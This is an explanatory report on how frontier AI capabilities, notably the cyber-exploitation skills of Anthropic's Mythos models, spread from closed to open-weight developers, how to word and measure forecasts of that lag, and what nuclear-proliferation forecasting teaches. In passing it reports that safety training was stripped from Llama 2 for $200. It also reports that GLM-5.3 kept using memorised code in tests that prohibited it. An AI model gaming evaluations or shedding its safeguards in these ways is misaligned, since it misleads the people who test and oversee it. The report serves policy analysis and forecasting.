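# Will frontier AI capabilities stay with a few developers? How they spread, and how to make and judge forecasts about it

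## What it means for an AI capability to stay with a few developers

New artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities usually appear first in the models of one company or a few, and reach others later. Frontier developers are the companies whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. A capability is in *confinement* while only a small, nameable set of developers has it, and its spread from them to others is called *diffusion*. Security teams, governments and the companies themselves have to guess how long confinement will last, and their guesses can be too long or too short.

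On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, but declined to put it on general sale, mainly because the model was skilled at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the scheme for giving selected partners access, reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. These are a company's claims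 about its own product, but Anthropic says the maintainers have since patched both flaws, which is fair evidence that they were real.

Anthropic held back the whole model, not only its security functions. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, partners used the model through the company's programming interface (API) and through cloud services, so they could send it work without receiving a copy. In June the company extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

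Such a *restricted release*, which gives a model or its most dangerous functions only to selected users, has few precedents. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Mythos* compares it with GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld because nobody knew how text generated on demand would affect the world. Anthropic, by contrast, was responding to a specific skill that had been tested. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it wrote for itself, did not require the decision, so the restriction was voluntary. This matters to a forecaster because a company can drop a voluntary restriction at any time, and its competitors are not bound by it.

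Anthropic wanted the delay to give its partners time to repair flaws. It expected others to reach the same skill before long, perhaps including some with no commitment to safe deployment. Attackers can use a flaw only until the fix is installed on the machines that matter, so newcomers cannot use the flaws that partners find and repair first. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the plan, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. But Anthropic wrote that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, and Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme that reviewed the months since April, judged that faster discovery had not led to faster repair. The head start therefore did more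 for finding flaws than for removing them, and the number found overstates the gain in safety.

### What another party needs in order to have the capability

A trained language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called *model weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists what is needed to produce them: data from which the model learns; algorithms, which include both the model's design and the training method; computing power, which at the frontier means thousands of specialised chips in a data centre; and skilled people to make all of it work together.

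Which of these a newcomer needs depends on what it wants to do.

| Aim | Weights | Method, data and staff | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model as a service | No | No | The provider's |
| Run and alter a copy | Yes | Moderate machine-learning skill | Enough to run it |
| Build an equal model | Produces its own | Yes | Enough to train it |

The distance between running a copy and building an equal is enormous. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note. Altering a finished model can cost next to nothing. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published, and trained away its safety features with $200 and a single graphics chip. The altered model then complied with requests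 for harmful information in the vast majority of cases. (Both figures are old and the models differ in size, so the exact ratio means little. Serving a large public is also another matter: across all users, running a model generally takes many times the computing power of training it.)

The method has become harder for outsiders to learn. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observe that such knowledge now spreads mainly through leaks, parallel invention and employees who change companies. Anyone who obtains the weights needs neither the method nor the training budget, because the weights already contain the result of both.

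The most important distinction between models on the market is therefore who can get the weights. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights, so others can use the model only as a service. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*.

### Three things that "spread" can mean

People say a capability has spread when another developer builds an equally capable model, when outsiders get access to one, or when anyone can download and modify one. These events have different consequences, and in the case of Mythos, some happened without the others almost immediately.

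If confinement means that only Anthropic could build a model of Mythos Preview's class, it ended, or nearly ended, within weeks of the model's announcement. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed models, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever observed in its tests. Both went well beyond the trend that AISI had estimated in February, in which cyber capability doubled every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The two models may still differ in capability, since beating the same trend doesn't make them equal.

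The use of Anthropic's models widened more slowly, and under the company's control. By November 2026 a successor, Mythos 5.2, was available to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Fable 5.2, which was released more broadly, is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. So many people were using the model, while its most dangerous functions stayed with a few to the extent that the safeguards held. Use can also shrink. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that suspended all access to the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access to that model for a set of US organisations.

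Anthropic keeps its weights private, so whether people can download the capability depends on how good other developers' open-weight models have become. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, by the security firm Irregular. The firm set the model 13 simulated attacks, in each of which it had to choose a path, carry out dependent steps and recover from failures. It refused none and completed three at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression earlier in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This result can't be compared with the 76.3% that Anthropic gives for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, the framework Irregular used, because each laboratory's score comes from its own set of tasks.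 A cautious reading is that by October 2026 anyone could download part of the capability but, with only three of the 13 scenarios completed, not all of it.

That part cannot be recalled. AISI points out that once weights are public, people can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. A directive could not suspend GLM-5.3 as one suspended Mythos 5.

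An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, goes further and agrees with those who think it is already too late to contain these capabilities. Its example is Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that appeared in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation found Kimi competitive with both on structured security tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill that led Anthropic to hold Mythos back. The example therefore supports a claim about general usefulness to attackers, but it does not show that the restricted capability had spread.

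### Four routes out of confinement

A capability can leave its first holders in four ways:

- *Independent replication*: another developer reaches the same capability by its own training, without the leader's weights or outputs.
- *Distillation*: a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, stronger model.
- *Open release*: someone who has a capable model, whether the original leader or a follower, publishes the weights.
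- *Theft or a leak*: the weights get out against the holder's will.

The list omits paid access because customers of a closed model can use a capability only for as long as the seller allows. Pilz and colleagues do count paid access as a means of diffusion, but they add that the developer keeps control of the interaction and can charge for, monitor and block use. Access matters here mainly because it provides the stronger model's outputs, which distillation requires.

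The routes also combine. A follower may spend a year replicating a capability and then publish it, which takes it from two holders to everyone in a day. A thief may keep the weights secret, which adds one holder but leaves the number of publicly known holders unchanged, or post them online, which has the same effect as an open release. An estimate of how far behind rivals are is therefore not enough to predict how long a capability will stay with a few developers, because that also depends on what those who hold the weights decide to do.

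### Who relies on these forecasts

Defenders need forecasts of how AI capabilities spread to decide what to repair first. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. If the gap is short, a hospital or a power company should patch whatever faces the internet and leave the rest. If it is long, slower and more thorough work is worthwhile, such as rewriting old programs in languages that prevent whole classes of error. Regulators face a similar choice. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, June 2026) reported an AISI official's warning about open models while financial regulators were asking for more information on frontier AI.

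Governments need forecasts to set export rules on chips and, more recently, on access to models. Sastry and colleagues warn that such controls become outdated quickly and can end up too loose or too strict. A control is too strict, for instance, when buyers can get the controlled item freely on the open market, because it then burdens the country's own firms without denying a rival anything. A government that expects a capability to spread sooner than it does gives up a control that would have worked for years.

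Companies need forecasts of how capabilities will spread when they decide whether to release a model. The case for holding a model back weakens if an equal model without safeguards is about to appear anyway, and a developer considering whether to publish weights will ask how much its release would add to what people can already download. But "others will have it soon" is a convenient belief for a company that wants to sell or publish, and if several companies act on it, they cause the early spread they predicted.

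### Why the question is mostly one of timing

Pilz and colleagues argue that AI capabilities spread by default, because the cost of training a model to any fixed level of performance keeps falling, so more parties can afford it. Chip controls, restricted release and good security at the laboratories slow this spread but don't reverse the fall in cost. Sastry and colleagues suggest that policy on computing power may therefore influence "not whether but *when*" a capability becomes available, to whom and for what purpose. They treat how far this is true as an open research question.

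On this view, the time before a capability spreads is what is valuable. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its arrival in malicious hands the "critical period". They propose that, during this period, leading developers test their models for dangerous skills, inform governments, and use their stronger models for defence, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Project Glasswing closely follows that last proposal. Pilz and colleagues urge particular caution about publishing a model's weights because doing so ends the critical period at once.

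This argument holds only if defenders can make use of the time before a capability spreads. Just Security, a law and policy publication, considers the Glasswing approach uniquely effective for cyber risks because the skill used to find a vulnerability is almost as useful for patching it. It expects that other risks may need other responses. Biological risks may be among them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model would easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Where offence has that kind of advantage, they think governments may have to restrict the development of the capability itself. In those cases, it again matters whether the capability spreads at all, and not only how soon.

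"When, not whether" is also a statement about the long run, while nearly every practical forecast has a deadline. Suppose a control delays the first open-weight model to match some other model from the summer of 2027 to the spring of 2028. The capability spreads either way, but the answer to whether it will spread by the end of 2027 changes from yes to no.

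## Stating the question and measuring the current lag

A forecast can reach its deadline without a clear answer if its wording is loose. Suppose that in July 2026 someone asked whether an open-weight model would match Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits by the end of the year. In August, Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) released GLM-5.3. Anthropic then compared the two models on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Someone who had forecast yes could argue that chance alone often produces a difference this small, and someone who had forecast no could answer that 50 is less than 56. Nobody can settle the dispute,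 because the question didn't define "match".

### What the question has to fix in advance

The threshold needs a named test, a score, a scoring method and a rule for near misses. The scoring method is easy to forget, but it can change the answer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Mythos Preview scores 57.2% on ExploitBench. Anthropic counts 56 complete exploits in 410 attempts, which is less than 14%. The figures differ because CAISI gives partial credit for 16 separate achievements, from triggering a crash to running code of the attacker's choice, while Anthropic counts only complete exploits. A question that named only ExploitBench and a score of 50% could therefore resolve as true under CAISI's method and fall far short under Anthropic's.

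The question must also define a new holder as either any second developer, such as OpenAI with GPT-5.5, or only a developer that publishes its weights. It should count only holders that outsiders can observe, which excludes a thief who keeps the weights secret. A question about open weights should specify whether being able to download a model is enough to count as holding it, because few of the people who can download the largest models have the machines to run them.

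The lag can be measured from when a model first exists inside the company, when the company announces it, or when customers can use it. Confinement actually begins on the internal date, but outsiders rarely learn it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of models, lists OpenAI's o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. Choosing one date over the other changes any lag behind o3 by 117 days, about as long as the average lag that Epoch AI measured in early 2026.

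The end of the period is ambiguous in the same way. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, its weights were not yet public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026). Z.ai has since put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models (*GLM-5.3*). Such delays are common enough that the charts in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) have a separate label for models whose developers have promised weights but not released them. For a forecast about copies that nobody can recall, the period should end when the public can download the weights.

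Evidence that a model qualifies comes even later. GLM-5.2 was released on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's assessment of it is dated 8 July. GLM-5.3 was released in August, and the press reported Anthropic's results for it on 1 October. A question that closes on its deadline will miss models that qualified in the last few weeks, so it should count models released by the deadline and accept test results published for some months afterwards.

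Finally, the question has to name who judges whether one model has caught up with another, and a body with no model to sell is the better choice. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, using its own unpublished programming test, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. When GLM-5.2 came out, Opus 4.7 was two months old and Opus 4.6 was more than four months old, so the lag is at least twice as long by CAISI's judgment as by Z.ai's.

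With these points settled, the July question might read: "Will any developer, in any country, make public by 31 December 2026 the weights of a model that scores at least 55% on ExploitBench, by CAISI's scoring, in a CAISI result published by 31 March 2027?" The 55% threshold is two standard errors below Mythos Preview's score, so a near tie counts as a match. If CAISI publishes no such result, because it has tested no new open model or has dropped the benchmark, the question is void. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A rerun by CAISI could easily put it above the threshold, but both forecasters would now accept the result either way.

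### How the threshold changes the answer

Semgrep, a company that makes tools for finding flaws in code, tested whether models could spot one common error, the insecure direct object reference. An application with this error fetches whatever record a user asks for without checking that the user may see it, so changing a number in a web address might open another customer's invoice. Semgrep scored the models by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall R (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

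F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a bare prompt. Opus 4.6, the best of three Claude models that Semgrep ran in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, scored 37%, according to SC Media. Semgrep warned that this was one run on one dataset with one class of flaw, so a two-point lead means little. The software around the model mattered more than which model was used. GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Opus 4.8 scored 53% inside a Semgrep program that lists an application's entry points and directs the model to each.

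Even so, a question about matching Claude Code at detecting this flaw would have resolved yes. For a higher threshold, Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison gave the opposite answer. He told SC Media that Mythos stood apart because it could turn a suspicion into a working, verified exploit at scale, and said, "Nothing open-weight is close to that." His view fits CAISI's July results, in which GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

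His statement was out of date within weeks. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows the main run. In *GLM-5.3*, the company claims that the model more than doubles its predecessor's scores on exploitation benchmarks. Whether this counts as catching up depends on the threshold one chooses.

| Threshold | Open-weight model | Closed model | Who ran the test |
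|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting one class of flaw (F1) | GLM-5.2: 39% | Opus 4.6: 37% | Semgrep |
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| Complete V8 exploits in 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 | Anthropic |
| Progress towards V8 exploits (ExploitBench) | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Exploit tasks done in a six-hour test (ExploitGym) | GLM-5.3: 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Z.ai |

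Z.ai wants users for GLM-5.3, and Anthropic was arguing that the model is dangerous. Both had reasons to rate it highly, so its shortfall against Mythos 5 is the most believable part of the table. Anthropic also ran a harder internal test, in which GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Kumari reports that earlier models, including GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, did so in none of them.

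Thresholds lower than all of these are also useful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, and turned them into one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A fix shows where the flaw is, so this takes less skill than finding one unaided. For a defender who wants to know whether slow patching is dangerous, the relevant capability had already spread, even though no open model had been shown to match Mythos 5.

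### Lag in time and gap in points

Two measures describe the distance between open and closed models, one in time and the other in points. An open-weight model's *lag* is its release date minus the date a closed model first reached its score. The *gap* on a given day is the best closed model's score minus the best open model's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates lags for 3 December 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo,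 scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points above Kimi and 45 above Ergo.

Matching Fable 5.1 took 64 days, but open models are 93 days behind today. The second figure is the standing lag, which rises by one day every day until a better open model comes out, and then drops. If new leading open models arrive at regular intervals, the average standing lag equals the lag at release plus half the interval. For example, if they are always 64 days behind at release and appear every 60 days, the average standing lag is 94 days. A forecaster who compares one organisation's figure for lag at release with another's average standing lag may therefore mistake a difference in method for a disagreement.

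The lag also depends on who counts as a holder. On the same day and the same index, it was almost twice as long when only American developers counted as when all developers did.

The gap in capability can widen sharply while the lag in time barely changes. Epoch AI's main measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. On this scale, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which left Kimi K2.6 almost 8 points behind, although the standing lag had grown by only three days.

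Raschka's figures for earlier flagships at release are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Together with the 64 and 175 days above, they vary widely and show no steady trend.

### What the measurements found

Published estimates of the lag range from about three to seven months. Some are averages over many models. Others, such as those from the tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), are based on finding the closed model that a particular open model resembles.

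| Source | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months (3.5 before rounding; 90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025; a statistical tie counts as caught up |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | ECI, 1 January to 28 May 2026; a statistical tie counts as caught up |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Trend fitted to METR's data on task length |
| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | GLM-5.2 against the closed models with similar results |
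| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months on cyber | GLM-5.2 on short tasks and on simulated networks |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months on cyber | GLM-5.3 on a version of the ECI for cyber skills |

Epoch AI calculated the average lag differently in its two general estimates. In 2025, it took each score level that both open and closed models had reached and measured how much later the open models got there. In 2026, it took the best open model available on each day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Both methods count a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2 is counted as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, even though it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. To test for a tie, the 2026 method repeatedly resamples the benchmark results at random and recalculates the index. It counts a tie if the open model comes out ahead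 in at least 5% of the samples.

Epoch AI describes the newer lag as slightly larger than the older one. The evidence that the lag grew is thin, because the method changed and four months is well within the earlier interval. The averages also cover very different episodes. Epoch AI rates Llama 3.1 405B as level with the best closed model of its day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the lag fell to zero until OpenAI released o1-mini. Raschka, who uses another index and requires an equal or higher score, puts the same Llama model 71 days behind.

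Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, worked with data from METR, a research organisation that rates a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Mozilla's estimated lag of 4.4 months means that closed models handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models do. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027, but it would be rash to forecast this because Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction and small errors in either growth rate move the date by many months. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, Mozilla advocates open models and its technology chief has described the report as partly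 advocacy. Its 4.4-month estimate still agrees with the figure from Epoch AI, which does not advocate open models.

AISI tested hacking skill in two ways. In 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. In the longer tests, a model has to break into a simulated network step by step. One network has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has fewer networks than tasks and because a model may stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had given lags of 6 to 10 months, so the lag appears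 to have shrunk.

In its own tests, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, but overall it rated GLM-5.2 level only with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. Epoch AI found the opposite pattern, a longer lag on cyber than overall. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* summarises another study, which rated models by the length of hacking task they could complete and found GLM-5 to be 5.7 months behind. No two of these sources used exactly the same tests, and a lag of four to seven months is a fair summary of their findings.

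All of the cyber figures depend on successive GLM models from one company, Zhipu AI. The other open model AISI tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the 32-step network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier for hacking. If Zhipu AI stopped publishing weights, the lag could grow by months even if nothing changed at the closed laboratories.

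Few measurements of the lag cover anything other than hacking or general capability. On Epoch AI's test of visual and spatial reasoning, which uses 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models are about seven months behind.

### Why a gap of 8 points does not mean 4 months

If the best closed score rises at a steady rate, lag and gap convert into each other:

lag = gap / rate of progress

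Epoch AI's study of May 2026 found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI's estimates of how fast the closed frontier advances are 14 and 15 points a year. Dividing the gap by these rates gives a lag of 6.4 to 6.9 months, but the study's headline figure was 4 months.

An unusual period of progress doesn't explain the difference. The index rose at about 13 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 (159.4), and slower progress at the frontier makes the calculated lag longer.

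The rule about ties explains most of the discrepancy. The gap is one score minus another, while the four-month lag counts an open model as having caught up even when the closed model scores somewhat higher. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The tie rule therefore accounts for two months, or about two and a half points at the frontier's pace of 15 points a year. The remaining difference is small enough to be rounding, since a gap of 7.5 points also rounds to 8 and equals exactly six months at that pace.

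So a forecaster should choose the figure that fits the question. Six months is the better starting point for forecasting when an open model will score at least as high as a given closed one, and using the headline figure of four months would make that forecast about two months too early. Four months suits a forecast of when tests can no longer distinguish the two.

Averages over five months are also a poor guide to the gap on a particular day. By Mozilla's reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap on 1 September 2026 was 5 points, which converts to about four months with no allowance for ties. Mozilla adds that the gap resets with every release cycle.

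### Which way the measurements err

Leaving out unreleased models makes the measured lag too short. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public benchmark results, and it says that leading laboratories do not always release their best models. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Amazon Ergo when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, Ergo's lag at release would be 238 days, not 175. The bias is worst for models under restricted release, and questions about confinement are usually about those models.

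Tuning to public benchmarks also makes the lag look too short. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. Training on a stronger model's outputs may have a similar effect. CAISI's results fit this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and the closed Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On CAISI's unpublished PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

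Memorisation can inflate scores too, though its effect on the lag is less clear. Irregular, the security firm that tested GLM-5.3 on simulated attacks, also asked the model to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In separate tests that prohibited using memorised code, GLM-5.3 repeatedly used it anyway. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code as well, so the scores overstate the skill of both open and closed models.

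Other errors make the lag look too long. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. In October 2025 Epoch AI had too few results to score some new open models, and warned that the current gap was probably smaller than it looked. People who download a model can spend months improving the software around it, and Semgrep's experiment suggests that this can help more than switching to a newer model.

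In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and the present one of agents that carry out long tasks. They argue that every benchmark is useful only in its era, because developers raise their scores on it until it no longer separates good models from better ones. Old tests therefore make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, but on PortBench Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2.

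Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the gap grows and shrinks in cycles. A leading laboratory makes an advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close in. By their measurements, open models have caught up with each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. Three eras give only two such comparisons, and the team picked its benchmarks by a mixture of "personal taste and popularity", so the halving is a weak basis for a forecast. The cycle matters more, because a lag measured late in an era will understate the lag after the next jump. AISI similarly warns that its own figures are not a prediction of whether open models will repeat the leaps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

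Even a maintained index can change before a forecast resolves. On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on 1 September 2026. Later that month, on version 4.3, it was nine points behind Fable 5.1. Part of the difference comes from a newer closed model and part from a new set of tests, and Tom's Hardware cautions that the two sets of numbers are not comparable. A forecasting question that runs for a year should name the index version, because otherwise a change to the index may determine the outcome.

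An average such as the overall lag of four months can also hide large differences between skills, including a capability that nobody has matched. Mozilla found Kimi K3 ahead of every closed model at building web pages. On professional knowledge work, it trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which under the usual formula means judges would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. When models had to retrieve several facts from a text of a million tokens (word fragments), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

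Capabilities that have not yet been matched also distort any average of completed lags, because they have no end date and drop out of the calculation. On 8 July 2026, the date of CAISI's assessment, 92 days had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and no open model in CAISI's results came near its score on ExploitBench. The lag for that capability should have been recorded as "more than 92 days". Leaving it out would have kept only the capabilities that spread quickly and made the next one look likely to spread just as fast. By the time Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, 129 days had passed, and whether the lag ended then depends on the rule for ties.

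## What forecasts of nuclear proliferation got right and wrong

Measurements of the lag between AI developers cover only a few years, which is too short to show how forecasts that a technology will stay with a few developers tend to fail. The record for nuclear weapons is longer. Only the United States had the bomb in 1945, officials and scholars soon began forecasting who would get it next, and most of the dates they gave have passed. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) reviews six decades of these forecasts for the Brookings Institution, using declassified American intelligence estimates and published work in English. Forecasters expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb later than it did, and then expected far more countries to follow than actually did.

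### The Soviet bomb came early

In 1946, a year after the first American test, US intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, analysts at the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were almost certain that the Russians could not have one before 1951 and doubted that they would before 1953, but said they could not estimate a probable date. By July 1948 they had done so. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gives mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible", and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA circulated the same projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb.

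A history published by the CIA concludes that projections of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate. The first Soviet test came about four months before the start of the range projected in 1946, and almost four years before the later central date of mid-1953. That later date implied that the Soviet Union would be eight years behind the United States, but the actual lag was four years.

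The analysts had learned little that justified the extra precision. In their 1948 estimate, they admitted that they could not determine the exact status of the Soviet project. They had heard that by mid-1947 its slow pace was alarming the top Soviet leadership, which suggested delay but also showed how badly the leadership wanted the bomb. After the test, CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) attributed the success to the programme's top priority. The analysts had also projected Soviet progress from American, British and Canadian experience, which was a poor guide because espionage shortened the Soviet work.

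US forecasters made a worse mistake in their earliest date for the first Soviet nuclear test than in their most likely date. On 1 July 1949, eight weeks before the test, a joint committee of US agencies gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. The committee could not tell how far the Soviet project had got, so it had no grounds for ruling out 1949.

Other officials prepared for an early test without forecasting one. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes how Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a way to detect Soviet tests, to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". By the spring of 1949, an interim monitoring network was running routinely. To justify the network, Strauss needed to believe only that an early test was possible and that missing it would be damaging.

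### Far fewer countries followed than forecasters expected

Once several countries had the bomb, forecasters began asking which country would get it next and how many would follow. They called this the Nth country problem.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 countries able to make two to four plutonium bombs within five years | Two of the 12, France and China, had tested a bomb by 1965 |
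| Robert McNamara, February 1963 | At least eight new nuclear powers within ten years | Two of the eight he named, China and Israel |
| John F. Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 by the 1970s | Seven at the end of 1974, counting Israel and India |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | 32 by 1995 | Six in 1996, or seven counting India |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries with the potential and the incentive | Two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa |

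*The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) counted nine nuclear states. The newest was North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. According to Yusuf, at least 19 countries would have had the bomb by 2009 if all those that forecasters ever treated as leading suspects had built one.

The National Planning Association, an American research group, did the most systematic of these studies. It ranked countries by measures of technical and industrial strength, and placed eight countries that lacked trained staff and six that lacked the money below the 12 in the table. The association claimed only that the 12 would be able to build bombs, so it was not wrong about Canada and Sweden, which chose not to. But the ranking was a poor guide to which countries would build them. Four of its 26 countries did: France, China and India from the top group, and South Africa from the bottom one. Israel,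 Pakistan and North Korea also built bombs but were in none of the three groups. Yusuf notes that this was the only forecast in his survey that explicitly stated the basis for its projections, so readers could at least see that it measured industry and left out motive.

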